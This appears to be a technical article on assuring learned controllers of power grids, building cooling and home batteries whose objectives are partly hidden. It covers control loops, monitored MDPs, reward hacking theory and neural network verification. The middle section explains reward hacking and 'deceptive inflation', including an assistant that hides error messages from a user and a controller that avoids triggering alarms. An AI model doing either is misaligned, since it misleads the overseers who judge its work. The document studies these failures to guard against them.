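# Assuring learned controllers of physical infrastructure when their objectives are only partly observed

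## Learned infrastructure controllers and what it means to assure them

A learned controller is software that learns its rule for choosing control actions from data or from trial and error, whereas a conventional controller follows a rule written by an engineer. Companies have tried learned controllers on the cooling plants of buildings and data centres, and researchers are developing them to manage voltages, batteries and switching in electricity networks. Assuring such a controller means building justified confidence that it meets stated claims, using evidence and an argument that connects the evidence to the claims. This is harder than assuring hand-written software because engineers cannot find out why a valve opened by reading a line of code in a trained neural network, and because the operator usually has some goals that are neither measured by instruments nor listed in any document.

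### From the sensor to the control room

Physical plant runs on control loops. A sensor measures some property, such as the temperature of the air in a duct. A controller compares the reading with a target value, called the setpoint, and sends a command to an actuator, such as a valve, breaker, switch or motor. The actuator changes the physical process, the sensor measures the result, and the cycle repeats. In its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), which covers the computers and networks that monitor and run physical equipment, the US standards institute NIST describes industrial plant as many such loops working together.

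The rule inside most of these loops is old and simple. In *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, a review of heating, ventilation and air-conditioning, Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026) give the standard form, proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which adds up three terms, each with its own multiplier or gain:

$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\dot{e}(t)$$

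Here $e$ is the error, the gap between setpoint and measurement, and $u$ is the command to the actuator. The proportional term alone always leaves some error. After a step $\Delta r$ in the setpoint of a plant with gain $K$, the error settles at $\Delta r/(1+KK_p)$. The integral term removes this remaining error by adding up past error until the command is large enough. Building engineers mostly leave out the derivative term because heating systems respond slowly. An engineer can therefore describe the whole controller with two or three numbers and work out on paper what each does.

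Control loops can also be layered, with a slow loop calculating the setpoint for a faster one below it. The lowest layer consists of protection devices, such as the relay that opens a breaker when a current is dangerously high. According to NIST, most of these devices have local programming that lets them act without instructions from the control centre. In the next layer, local controllers each hold one temperature, pressure or flow at its setpoint. Above them is supervisory control, in which a central computer collects readings from many field devices, every 5 or 60 seconds in NIST's example, and sends out new setpoints as needed.

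A learned controller can attach to this stack in several places. It can tune the gains of an existing PID loop, replace the loop, work jointly with a planning method, or generate setpoints and schedules from above (Haghighat Damavandi et al.). These arrangements differ in how much authority the software has over the same physical loop. Most learned controllers that have run on real equipment, including those in the commercial cooling trials, generate setpoints. Building temperatures change slowly enough to leave several minutes for computation, and the old loops and protections stay in place underneath. The operator can also keep a fallback controller, the conventional system that takes over when the learned one stops. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, joint guidance from the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and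 ASD's ACSC) and their partners, recommends such a fallback for any process that uses AI.

The layers underneath limit the damage that a bad setpoint can do, but they can also turn reasonable commands into bad outcomes. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues simulated a heating plant that shuts down from 22:00 to 06:00 while the local loop stays active. The shutdown command was reasonable, but for eight hours the loop's integral term accumulated an error that the loop could not correct. At restart, the integral term held the valve fully open, and the room overshot its 21 °C setpoint by more than 6 °C. When the loop was also disabled overnight, the overshoot stayed below half a degree. Protection devices respond only to the quantities they measure, so a battery can age too fast without tripping a relay.

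### Trial and error, or a model and a plan

Reinforcement learning is the usual method for finding a supervisory rule by trial and error. At each step $t$ the controller receives a description of the plant, the state $s_t$, and chooses an action $a_t$, for example a set of new temperatures. It then receives a number, the reward $r_t$. The policy $\pi$ is the rule that maps states to actions, and training adjusts it to raise the expected total

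$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right]$$

in which the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The policy is commonly a neural network. Trial and error includes errors, and in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* Su, Wu and colleagues (2024) warn that conventional training explores unsafe operating regions. Developers of grid controllers therefore train them mostly in simulators.

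Model predictive control instead makes this kind of decision using a mathematical model of the plant. At every step, it searches for the sequence of actions predicted to minimize its objective function over a fixed horizon while satisfying the constraints. It applies only the first action, measures the plant again and repeats the search.

For assurance, the main difference is what an engineer can inspect. A predictive controller contains a model and a list of constraints, often in physical units, and control theory offers strong results on when it will be stable. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, judge that reinforcement learning policies satisfy constraints less readily, have little stability theory behind them, and behave unpredictably when conditions differ from those in training (distribution shift). However,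 a trained policy computes its answer quickly, whereas the optimiser in a nonlinear predictive controller may have no upper bound on its solution time. In the applied comparisons they collected, model predictive control usually did better where a good model existed, by under 4% of cost in two studies and 16% in another. Reinforcement learning did better in some cases with poor models, but those studies had not tried robust control methods.

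The two methods differ less in practice. A predictive controller may use a model or cost function fitted to data, which makes it partly a learned controller. Its constraints can also be less strict than they appear. If no action satisfies all of them, the optimiser returns no command, so engineers often replace a strict limit with a penalty for crossing it. With either method, a person has to write down the reward or cost, and the optimiser has no access to anything that person left out.

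### A street of home batteries

Suppose a company controls the batteries in the homes along one street, all on the same feeder, the line that supplies them. Every quarter of an hour its software decides how much each battery charges or discharges. The company wants cheap energy, and meters record the cost. The network's rules set voltage limits, which instruments can check. The company also wants the batteries to last and the owners to be content, which includes having power when the grid fails, and nobody meters either of these. With $C$ for energy cost, $W$ for wear and $H$ for inconvenience to the owners, the company would like to maximise

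$$U = -(C + W + H)$$

while voltages stay within limits. The software receives only $-C$ and the limits. That is its proxy objective, the measurable quantity that stands in for what the operator wants. Two policies with equal energy bills and equal voltages get equal scores, however differently they treat the batteries and the people.

Vemula and Gajula (2026), in *Adaptive Reliability Reserves for Residential Battery Fleets*, simulated a setting similar to this street, using 100 Houston homes with 2024 electricity prices and county outage records. They counted an outage as covered if the battery carried the whole household for the first five hours, or until the grid came back if that was sooner. A fixed rule that always held back 20% of the charge covered 75.0% of outages. A rule that raised the reserve when a forecast of county outages crossed a threshold covered 86.5% and earned about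 $10 more per home per year, although the uncertainty interval for the gain in coverage extended to zero. The best of ten policies trained by reinforcement learning covered 96.3% of outages, and the worst covered 31.1%. The best policy earned about $26 less than the fixed rule. All ten earned less than the fixed rule, and three also covered fewer outages. Their training had included a penalty for failing to cover an outage, so a term in the reward did not by itself secure the service. The outages at individual homes were simulated because the public records give only county totals.

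Vemula and Gajula replayed three days of battery activity on a synthetic model of an Austin feeder and found that the modeled feeder already exceeded voltage and line limits with no batteries in use. A feeder can exceed its limits even when every battery stays within its own power rating. Coordinating devices with a learned policy does not reliably help either. *Reinforcement Learning for Vehicle-to-Grid Voltage Regulation* (2026), a study of charging hubs for electric vehicles, found that a droop rule could still outperform the learned controller under aggressive stress. With a droop rule, each device adjusts its power in proportion to the voltage at its own connection.

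The obvious way to account for wear is to include it in the reward. *Degradation-Aware Frequency Regulation of a Heterogeneous Battery Fleet via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this and compares the result with baselines that ignore wear, scoring them by counting charge cycles afterwards. But a cycle count is itself a model of wear, and the choice of model can change which policy appears gentler. Vemula and Gajula ran two ageing models on the same battery histories. The one that counts energy throughput predicted a yearly capacity loss of 0.54% under the fixed 20% reserve and 0.39% under a policy that keeps batteries nearly full. The other, which also accounts for temperature and time spent at high charge, predicted 4.40% and 5.75% respectively. A controller trained on either model would learn to reduce the wear which that model predicts, which may not match the actual wear.

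### How an objective can be partly observed

Some parts of an objective are unmeasured. For example, no instrument on the street records whether an owner minded a night with the battery nearly empty. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) formalises this by placing a monitor between the plant and the learner. The monitor shows the learner a proxy reward or nothing, but the learner is still judged on the true reward. This differs from a sparse reward, which is mostly zero but always visible. The monitor may also work only in certain places, as in an example from *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) where only some areas have instruments. If the reward is never visible anywhere, any policy could be the best one, a case that *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls hopeless.

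Other parts of the objective are measured, but late or through a poor proxy. Lost battery capacity shows up over months and years, while the controller acts every fifteen minutes. The harm from a thin reserve appears only when an outage follows. Of the 1,826 days from 2021 to 2025 that Vemula and Gajula examined in Texas, 107 had extreme electricity prices and 28 had very large outages. Only four days had both, all during Winter Storm Uri. On nearly all the other days, selling the reserve looks like a good decision. A company that judged its controller by an ordinary year of records would have almost no data on the days that matter most to the owners.

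Staff also know things they have never written down. An installer may remember which house on the street runs medical equipment, and a dispatcher may avoid a certain switching sequence because it once went badly. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that safety-related edge cases are difficult to capture in industrial data without operators' expertise. Moral limits often go unwritten too, since no one expects to need them. RAND, the American policy research organisation, gives the example of an AI system that diverts energy away from older, less efficient homes to improve the grid's performance. Talking to the people who run the network might prevent this, but a better sensor would not. Wear, by contrast, would require a better ageing test or more time.

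A partly observed objective is a different problem from a partly observed physical state. Engineers have long controlled plants they cannot fully measure, a problem formalised as a partially observable Markov decision process. Software can estimate the voltage at a house without a voltmeter from neighbouring readings, using the laws of circuits. Reiter and colleagues explain that a recent history of observations and actions is often enough to reconstruct the relevant state. No comparable law connects the voltage at a house to what its occupants would accept. An operator could know every current and temperature on the street exactly and still not know how much reserve the owners want. Battery wear involves both problems, because lost capacity is a physical quantity that is hard to estimate, while how much profit to give up for a longer battery life is part of the objective.

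### What assurance may claim

Assurance can support several claims, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another. The narrowest claim is that the controller meets its specification, the written and checkable statement of what it must and must not do. Even this claim can be ambiguous. "Voltage stays within 5% of nominal" may mean that some violation measure $h$ does not exceed zero at any step, that the expected discounted sum of $h$ stays below an allowance $\varepsilon$, or that the discounted sum stays below $\varepsilon$ with at least a stated probability. Su and colleagues describe all three forms in published grid controllers. The expected-sum form permits brief excursions that the step-by-step form forbids. Training methods that only add a penalty for violations encourage compliance without guaranteeing it, and even a limit that holds in theory may fail in deployment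 because the simulator differs from the real network.

A larger claim is that the specification captures what the operator wants. In the battery simulation, the narrower claim holds but this one fails. Vemula and Gajula gave their controller a safety filter, a component that changes or blocks a proposed action that would break a constraint, and they note that enforcing physical limits in this way does not establish reliable backup. They then added an override that charges every battery towards 90% during a severe-weather alert. They proved that, with this override, the battery covers the first five hours of an outage whatever trades the learned policy proposes, provided that the alert lasts long enough beforehand, the battery is available to charge, and the household's demand stays within the battery's power and energy. The proof is sound, but owners also want power when an outage comes with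 too little warning for the guarantee to apply. The largest battery may need four hours of warning, and only 19.5% of the 41 mass outages in the county records for 2019 to 2025 came after four continuous hours of alert.

The remaining claim is that both of these hold even under deliberate attack. Proofs and tests usually assume inputs that nobody has tampered with. NIST's list of incidents that operators may face includes unauthorised changes to commands and alarm thresholds, and false information that disguises such changes. In a false data injection attack, the attacker feeds falsified measurements to a controller or to its operators. On the battery street, an attacker could prevent the override from starting by suppressing the weather alert, and all the software would still work as written. An attacker could also exploit gaps in the specification. For example, they could damage the batteries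 by cycling them hard while keeping bills and voltages normal, because no alarm covers battery wear.

No single kind of evidence reaches all of this.

| Kind of evidence | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Which objectives a controller could learn from a given kind of feedback | Whether a real plant fits the assumptions |
| Mathematical verification | That a trained controller meets a written specification across a modelled range of conditions | Errors in the model, and wishes missing from the specification |
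| Built-in and run-time guarantees | That commands stay within written limits during operation | Whether those limits protect what the operator cares about |
| Simulation | Behaviour under rare stress, and the harm from a wrong objective when the experimenter has coded the right one | Whether the simulator resembles the plant |
| Attack experiments | Whether particular manipulations succeed | Attacks that nobody tried |
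| Field trials | Performance on real equipment, and complaints that expose unwritten aims | Rare events and other sites |
| Operating records and incident investigations | Failures under real conditions, including gaps in the specification | Harm that nobody recorded |
| Audits under standards and law | That tests, documents and responsible people exist | How the controller will behave |

According to Su and colleagues, evidence from training and testing on real equipment is rare and comes mainly from buildings, because mistakes there carry manageable risk. Work on electricity networks relies largely on simulators.

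## Theory of what can be guaranteed when part of the objective is hidden

No amount of testing can show that a controller serves its operator if the answer depends on something that leaves no trace in the results. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be two objectives the operator might have, and let $X$ be everything that anyone records about the plant, including meter readings, alarms and bills. Suppose that, whichever policy $\pi$ runs the plant,

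$$P_\pi(X \mid \theta_1) = P_\pi(X \mid \theta_2)$$

A test is a rule that turns $X$ into a pass or a fail, so its verdict also has the same distribution under both objectives. If a policy is good under $\theta_1$ and bad under $\theta_2$, a test that passes it 95% of the time under $\theta_1$ also passes it 95% of the time under $\theta_2$. The chance of failing a good policy and the chance of passing a bad one add up to 1, so the test is no better than a coin toss. A longer trial doesn't help, because it only produces more of the same records. The operator has to record something new or assume a link between the hidden part and the recorded part, as engineers do when they use the laws of circuits to infer an unmeasured voltage.

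### The battery fleet in numbers

Suppose the company that runs the street of home batteries can use them gently or aggressively. In this invented example, gentle use saves $6,000 a year on energy and causes $1,000 of wear. Aggressive use saves $10,000 and causes either $1,000 or $8,000 of wear, depending on how these batteries age under hard cycling, which nobody has tested. Each policy's savings are the same however the batteries age, so the energy bills show which policy the company used but not how much wear aggressive use causes.

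| Policy | Net value if wear is light | Net value if wear is heavy | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Aggressive | 9 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Gentle use earns 5 whether wear turns out light or heavy, while aggressive use earns 9 if wear is light and 2 if it is heavy. A company that plans for the worst case therefore picks gentle use. Minimising the largest regret is also a reasonable rule, but it favours aggressive use. Regret is the gap between what a choice earns and what the better choice would have earned in the same circumstances. Gentle use has a regret of 4 if wear is light, and aggressive use has a regret of 3 if wear is heavy. A company willing to assign probabilities to the two cases would compare averages. Aggressive use averages 5.5 at even odds, and its average stays above 5 as long as the chance of heavy wear is below 4/7.

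The records cannot show which rule is right, because that depends on how much the company minds each kind of mistake. Anyone making an assurance argument for either policy has to state which rule they rely on. The company can also hedge by using only 4/7 of the batteries aggressively. If savings and wear both scale with the number of batteries, this limits the regret to about 1.7 in either case.

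A perfect inspection would let the company choose after learning how the batteries age. At even odds, it would then earn 9 or 5, an average of 7, so the inspection is worth $7 - 5.5 = 1.5$. Inspecting only a sample of the batteries leaves some doubt, so it cannot be worth more. Under the worst-case rule, however, even a perfect inspection is worth nothing, and the company has no reason to inspect. The inspector may report heavy wear, so the company can count on only 5 with or without the inspection.

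### Learning when the reward is sometimes hidden

On a real street, what the company learns about wear depends partly on what it does, since it can pay for a capacity test. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, captured this by giving the monitor between plant and learner its own state $s^m$, actions $a^m$ and reward $r^m$, alongside the plant's state $s^e$ and reward $r^e$. On the street, the monitor's state could record whether a technician is available, its action could order a test, and its reward could be minus the price. At each step the learner sees $r^m$ and, in place of $r^e$, a proxy reward

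$$\hat r^{\,e}_t \sim \mathcal{M}(r^e_t, s^m_t, a^m_t), \qquad \hat r^{\,e}_t \in \mathbb{R} \cup \{\bot\}$$

where $\bot$ means that no reward is visible. The learner's task is still to maximise the expected discounted sum of $r^e + r^m$. A battery wears out equally fast whether or not anyone tests it, and a learner that takes silence for approval will get this wrong.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling show in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* how simple treatments of missing rewards go wrong. They simulated a robot that waters plants and penalized it by 0.2 each time it used monitoring to see its reward. A learner that counted hidden rewards as zero ended up using monitoring all the time. Another, which discarded every step with a hidden reward, used monitoring whenever it watered a plant. A third fitted a model to the rewards it had seen and used the model's predictions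 for the rest. It came close to the best possible return and stopped using monitoring.

For a version of this method that keeps a separate entry for every state and action, there is a proof of convergence to an optimal policy. It has four conditions:

- The plant has a finite or countably infinite number of states and actions.
- With unlimited exploration, the learner visits every combination of plant state and monitor state infinitely often.
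- The learner has a nonzero chance of seeing the reward for each action in each plant state.
- The monitor is truthful, which means that it shows either the true reward or nothing.

All four are hard to satisfy in a working plant. Even the watering task, on a 10 by 10 grid with eight plants, has more than $10^{21}$ states. Visiting every state of a power network would mean causing dangerous overloads, which is acceptable only in a simulator. The chance of seeing a reward may also be nonzero but too small to help. In the Texas records, days that combined extreme prices with very large outages were so rare that collecting twenty of them would take about 25 years.

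The truthfulness condition is the easiest to overlook. A company without a capacity test might score wear with an ageing model. Vemula and Gajula's two ageing models disagreed about which policy was gentler, so at least one would be an untruthful monitor. The proof does not cover a learner that receives such a score, and more data would only reinforce the wrong ranking.

A learner may also fail to observe its reward even when it could. Many exploration methods are optimistic, meaning they assume that an untried action is excellent until the reward shows otherwise. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, in *Beyond Optimism*, describe a corridor with a small coin nearby, a large coin far away, and a button that carries a penalty but makes the coins' rewards visible. An optimistic learner values both coins equally highly, so it walks to the near one without pressing the button. It sees no reward, so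 it cannot correct its estimate and repeats the same behaviour. A fleet controller built this way would never order a capacity test that costs money. Their alternative directs the learner, at a slowly falling rate, towards the state-action pair it has tried least, and this method does converge. However, it requires the learner to deliberately try every pair, including actions that it predicts will be bad.

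If some reward can never be seen, the learner can only narrow the reward function down to a set that fits everything it could observe. Researchers call the problem unsolvable when no single policy is best for every function in that set. The battery fleet with no capacity test and only two available policies is unsolvable and also hopeless, because either policy could be best: gentle use if wear is heavy, and aggressive use if wear is light.

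*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* sets a weaker target for such cases, called minimax-optimality. The learner assigns the lowest possible value, $r_{\min}$, to every reward that it can never observe, and then finds the best policy under that assumption. For example, if one door certainly leads to gold and another leads to either a snake or a greater treasure, but the learner can never observe which, it takes the gold. The algorithm needs a separate routine to seek out rewards that are observable but hard to observe, because pessimism would otherwise stop it from trying. The paper proves that the algorithm reaches a nearly minimax-optimal policy after a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, which was the first such finite bound for monitored problems.

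The pessimistic answer is only as good as the bound supplied. In the fleet example, the company knows that wear is 1 under gentle use. Suppose it knew only that wear was between 1 and 8 under either policy. The worst case would be $6-8=-2$ for gentle use and $10-8=2$ for aggressive use, so a company following the worst-case rule would switch to aggressive use. When the bound is the same for every action, the rule subtracts the same amount from each, and the choice depends only on the visible savings. To protect the batteries, the company needs some evidence of how wear differs between the two policies.

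Learners can sometimes do better than the theory guarantees by extrapolating. In another version of the watering task, rewards were visible only in the left half of the room. The problem is formally unsolvable because the robot's observations don't rule out that plants on the right should stay dry. But a neural network trained on the left half predicted rewards on the right about equally well, with an error 1.004 times as large, and the robot watered both halves properly. Mohammedalamen and Bowling then put cacti on the right and deducted a point for watering one. The robot watered them about as often as the ordinary plants. The ratio of hidden to visible error exceeded two billion, partly because the error on visible rewards must have been almost zero.

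The experimenters could calculate that ratio because they had written the true rewards themselves. An operator who tests batteries at half of the homes and extrapolates to the rest cannot, and would not know whether the remaining homes are like the tested ones. Training the policy cautiously offers partial protection. The researchers trained 500 reward models from different starting points, then repeatedly sampled ten and trained the policy against the worst one or the worst five. These policies watered one kind of unfamiliar plant about a fifth as often as the original policy did, and still watered the ordinary plants. The method relies on the models disagreeing about whatever is unfamiliar, so it does not protect against a mistake they all share.

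### People who judge from a partial view

A person can also take the place of the instrument. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of runs, a program infers a score that would explain their choices, and training raises that score. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when these people see only part of each run. In their model, a run is a sequence of states $\vec s$ with true worth $G(\vec s)$. The person sees only the observations $O(\vec s)$ and forms a belief $B$, which gives a probability to each run that might lie behind them. The person then compares runs by their expected worth under that belief. If the program wrongly assumes that the person saw everything, and the same states always produce the same observations, it infers

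$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) = \sum_{\vec s'} B(\vec s' \mid O(\vec s))\, G(\vec s')$$

Training then maximises how good the runs look. Let $J$ be the average true worth of a policy's runs and $J_{\text{obs}}$ their average apparent worth. Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the average amounts by which the person overestimates and underestimates their true worth, respectively. Then $J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^+ - E^-$.

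Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparison with a reference policy. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if people overestimate it more (higher $E^+$) and it scores better (higher $J_{\text{obs}}$). It shows *overjustification* if people underestimate it less (lower $E^-$) but its true worth is lower (lower $J$). Neither definition requires the software to intend anything. They prove that when training yields a policy that is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy would have scored lower in training, the trained policy must show at least one of these failures relative to the optimal one. The trained policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the optimal policy, so its gap $E^+ - E^-$ must be larger. This requires a higher $E^+$, which makes the failure deceptive inflation, or a lower $E^-$, which makes it overjustification.

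Their examples involve an assistant that installs software and writes a log. It can hide error messages, or fill the log with detail that the user does not want. Similarly, if staff at a cooling plant grade each night from the alarm log, a controller could score well by running equipment hard in ways that trigger no alarm, or by wasting energy to show a wide temperature margin on the screen. Most plant controllers learn from a coded reward rather than from people's comparisons, but the last step of the argument holds for any two policies. If staff choose between two candidate controllers by what the screen shows and pick the worse one, the chosen controller shows inflation or overjustification relative to the one they rejected.

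A natural remedy is to tell the program what the person could see and what the person believed. Lang and colleagues calculated how much this helps. Let $\mathbf{B}$ be the matrix of the person's beliefs and $\Gamma$ the matrix that turns a reward for each state into a worth for each run. Even with unlimited comparisons, the program can determine $G$ only up to a constant and up to any element of

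$$\ker \mathbf{B} \,\cap\, \operatorname{im} \Gamma$$

The first set, $\ker \mathbf{B}$, contains the changes in worth that average out to zero under the person's belief for every possible observation. The second contains the changes that some reward function could produce. Consider a manager who sees only the energy bill and thinks light and heavy battery wear are equally likely. The manager values aggressive use at 5.5 if it is worth 9 with light wear and 2 with heavy wear, but also if it is worth 11 and 0, so a program cannot learn from comparisons of bills how bad the manager would consider the loss of the batteries.

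When the intersection contains only zero, the ambiguity disappears, and small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred worth. This is true of the installation task with the overlong log but not of the one with hidden errors. In four small experiments with a simulated person, the method that accounted for partial observation found the best policy three times, and the ordinary method never found it. The authors attribute one of the three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that some ambiguity remained in that experiment. They also construct a case in which a reward function that fits all the feedback leads to worse behaviour than ignoring partial observation would have.

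All of this assumes that someone knows the belief matrix, but people do not hold beliefs about the full state of a complicated plant. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people expect about the few features that matter to them. They also point to work that combines easily obtained judgements from partial views with harder-to-obtain judgements from full views, which amounts to carrying out some inspections.

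### When a proxy ranks policies the wrong way round

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, defined when a proxy such as the company's energy bill could mislead. Let $J_1$ be a policy's expected return under the true reward and $J_2$ its return under the proxy. The pair is *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

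$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

so that moving from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ improves the proxy and harms the true objective. In the fleet example the bill always favours aggressive use. The pair is hackable if wear is heavy and unhackable if wear is light, so the company cannot tell whether its own proxy is hackable.

Leaving out part of an objective is sometimes harmless. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. If the owner mentions only the attic and the bedroom, the robot's proxy objective never ranks a worse result above a better one. But if the owner mentions only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning it to cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth twice as much. Roughly, an omission is safe in this example if everything left out is worth no more in total than any single item included.

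This safety mostly disappears when the controller can choose from all policies, including those that pick actions at random with any probabilities. An unhackable proxy must then either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or be constant, unless the true reward is itself constant. A policy's return is a sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the rewards, so two reward functions correspond to two directions in the space of visit counts. Unless the directions agree, some small change in behaviour raises one return and lowers the other, and a policy with freely adjustable probabilities can make that change. Leaving wear out of the fleet's reward is therefore safe across all policies only if including it would never change their ranking.

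Restricting the controller to a finite list of policies guarantees that some proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward is unhackable, provided the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds this condition, which was missing from the original theorem. The visit counts of two policies always lie on one line, which is why the bill ranks gentle and aggressive use either correctly or exactly backwards. Even with a longer list, the theorem guarantees only that an unhackable proxy exists, not that the operator's proxy is unhackable.

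Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative. A proxy counts as hackable if it and the true objective rank a single pair of policies in opposite order, even if training would never reach that pair or the loss would be tiny. The loss can also be large, and they cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result that optimising a proxy that omits relevant features can drive the true value arbitrarily low, under assumptions that include diminishing returns. Researchers can test which of these happens in practice with experiments in which they code both the proxy and the true objective.

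A later definition by Laidlaw and colleagues may be more useful for infrastructure. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy is hackable if the policy that is best for the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. An operator could use the existing conventional controller as the reference and ask whether the optimised controller is worse than the one it replaces. That matters more than whether the proxy and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The comparison still requires the true reward, so the operator would have to inspect the hidden part or make an assumption about it.

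### What an engineer can still compute

Hidden quantities also limit planning. If battery aging is treated as a part of the plant's state that no instrument measures, the fleet becomes a partially observable Markov decision process. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can decide, for every such process with finitely many states, whether some policy earns more than a given threshold over an infinite horizon. They adapted a known result about probabilistic automata, which read a string of symbols and change state at random. No general procedure can determine whether some string makes such an automaton accept with more than a given probability. Planning for a controller whose sensors provide no information is the same kind of problem, because the plan is a string of actions and there is no general limit on how long a string one would have to try.

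Despite this undecidability, an engineer can approximate the best achievable value as closely as desired if the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1 and rewards are no larger than $r_{\max}$ in size, although the computation grows very quickly. Everything after step $T$ then changes the total by at most $\gamma^T r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $r_{\max}=1$, that is about 0.004 after a thousand steps. But no algorithm can always give a yes or no answer when the best value lies at the threshold or extremely close to it.

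Assurance also usually starts with a controller that already exists, and checking one policy is much easier than finding the best one. Suppose the controller has a finite memory and the plant model is finite and known. Each combination of plant state and memory state then becomes one state of an ordinary Markov chain, a process that moves at random according to fixed probabilities. With transition matrix $P$ and expected rewards $r$, the policy's value satisfies

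$$V = r + \gamma P V$$

which is a set of linear equations. A plant model with 1,000 states and a controller with 10 memory states give 10,000 equations, which a computer can solve. A similar system gives the probability of ever reaching an overload. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* contains a related result for policies without memory: in a finite model, the value is a ratio of polynomials in the policy's action probabilities.

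The calculation is only as accurate as the model of the plant. The same paper calls two models exploitable if, under the same reward, one policy scores higher than another in the first model but lower in the second. If policies may change over time without restriction, any two models that produce different policy rankings are exploitable, apart from trivial cases. However, the paper finds a planning horizon within which a relaxed version of this failure cannot occur. A correct reward therefore does not make it safe to optimise in an imperfect simulator over long horizons.

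A fixed policy may still need to observe rewards after training. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) shows this for objectives that combine several goals non-linearly. For example, a controller might serve two neighbours and be scored on the smaller of their two gains. The first step gives 4 units to one neighbour at random, and in the second step the controller can give 4 units to either. If it can see who received the first 4, it gives the next 4 to the other and always scores 4. If it has only a model that predicts the average of 2 each, it chooses wrongly half the time and averages 2. A controller trained from the start for hidden rewards would take a different action that gives 3 to each. A company that wants its batteries to treat households fairly may therefore need to keep measuring what each household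 receives while the controller runs. If it plans to remove the meters after commissioning, it should train and test the controller without them.

Where a hidden term stays hidden, a bound on it restores a weaker guarantee. Suppose an engineer has calculated that the fleet controller uses the batteries aggressively for a fraction $x$ of the time, and that savings and wear both scale with that fraction. If $w$ is the wear cost of constant aggressive use, the net value is

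$$(1-x)(6-1) + x(10-w) = 5 + x(5-w)$$

For $w$ between 1 and 8, this is at least $5-3x$. Limiting aggressive use to a third of the time therefore guarantees a value of at least 4, however the batteries age. A laboratory test showing that $w$ cannot exceed 5 would be enough to justify aggressive use all the time, even if its exact value remained unknown.

The same approach works with many hidden rewards at once. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that if the rewards are known only to lie in a convex compact set (closed, bounded and without gaps), some policy with the best worst-case value depends only on the current state, and engineers can compute it. This holds even if the controller can observe the rewards as they arrive, which is consistent with an inspection having no value under the worst-case rule. The guarantee covers only terms that somebody has listed and bounded, and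 staff in field trials could not always list their constraints in advance.

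## Mathematical verification of trained controllers

Once a constraint has been written down, software can sometimes prove that a trained controller obeys it for every input in a stated range, whereas tests cover only the inputs that were tried. A proof is possible because a neural network is a mathematical function that stays the same once its weights are fixed after training, even if a person would find it hard to read.

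The engineer chooses a set of inputs $\mathcal{X}$ and a set of forbidden outputs $\mathcal{Y}$. A program called a verifier then tries to settle one question:

$$\text{Is there an } x \in \mathcal{X} \text{ with } f(x) \in \mathcal{Y}\,?$$

On the street of home batteries, $\mathcal{X}$ could contain every set of readings in which the feeder voltage is already 4% or more below nominal, and $\mathcal{Y}$ every command to charge a battery from the grid. If the verifier finds readings in $\mathcal{X}$ that lead to a command in $\mathcal{Y}$, it can return them as a counterexample for the engineer to replay. If it proves that there are none, the controller never tells a battery to charge from the grid when the voltage is that low, even for combinations of readings that nobody thought to test. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning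 Policies*, call this step-wise verification, because it examines one decision at a time and ignores what the plant does next. They consider it the most mature kind of verification.

### Exact search

In most of this work, each neuron in the network computes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs and passes on $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, so it is either off (passing on 0) or on (passing on $z$). For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check. Exact methods therefore search through these patterns.

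A satisfiability solver switches neurons on or off one after another, checks whether the resulting constraints contradict each other, and backtracks when they do. A mixed-integer solver gives each neuron a variable $b$ that must be 0 or 1. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, write out the constraints for a neuron whose sum lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$ and whose output is $\hat z$:

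$$\hat z \ge 0, \qquad \hat z \ge z, \qquad \hat z \le u\,b, \qquad \hat z \le z - l(1-b)$$

The output $\hat z$ must equal $z$ when $b=1$ and $0$ when $b=0$. The solver can then search for the input that causes the largest violation of a limit.

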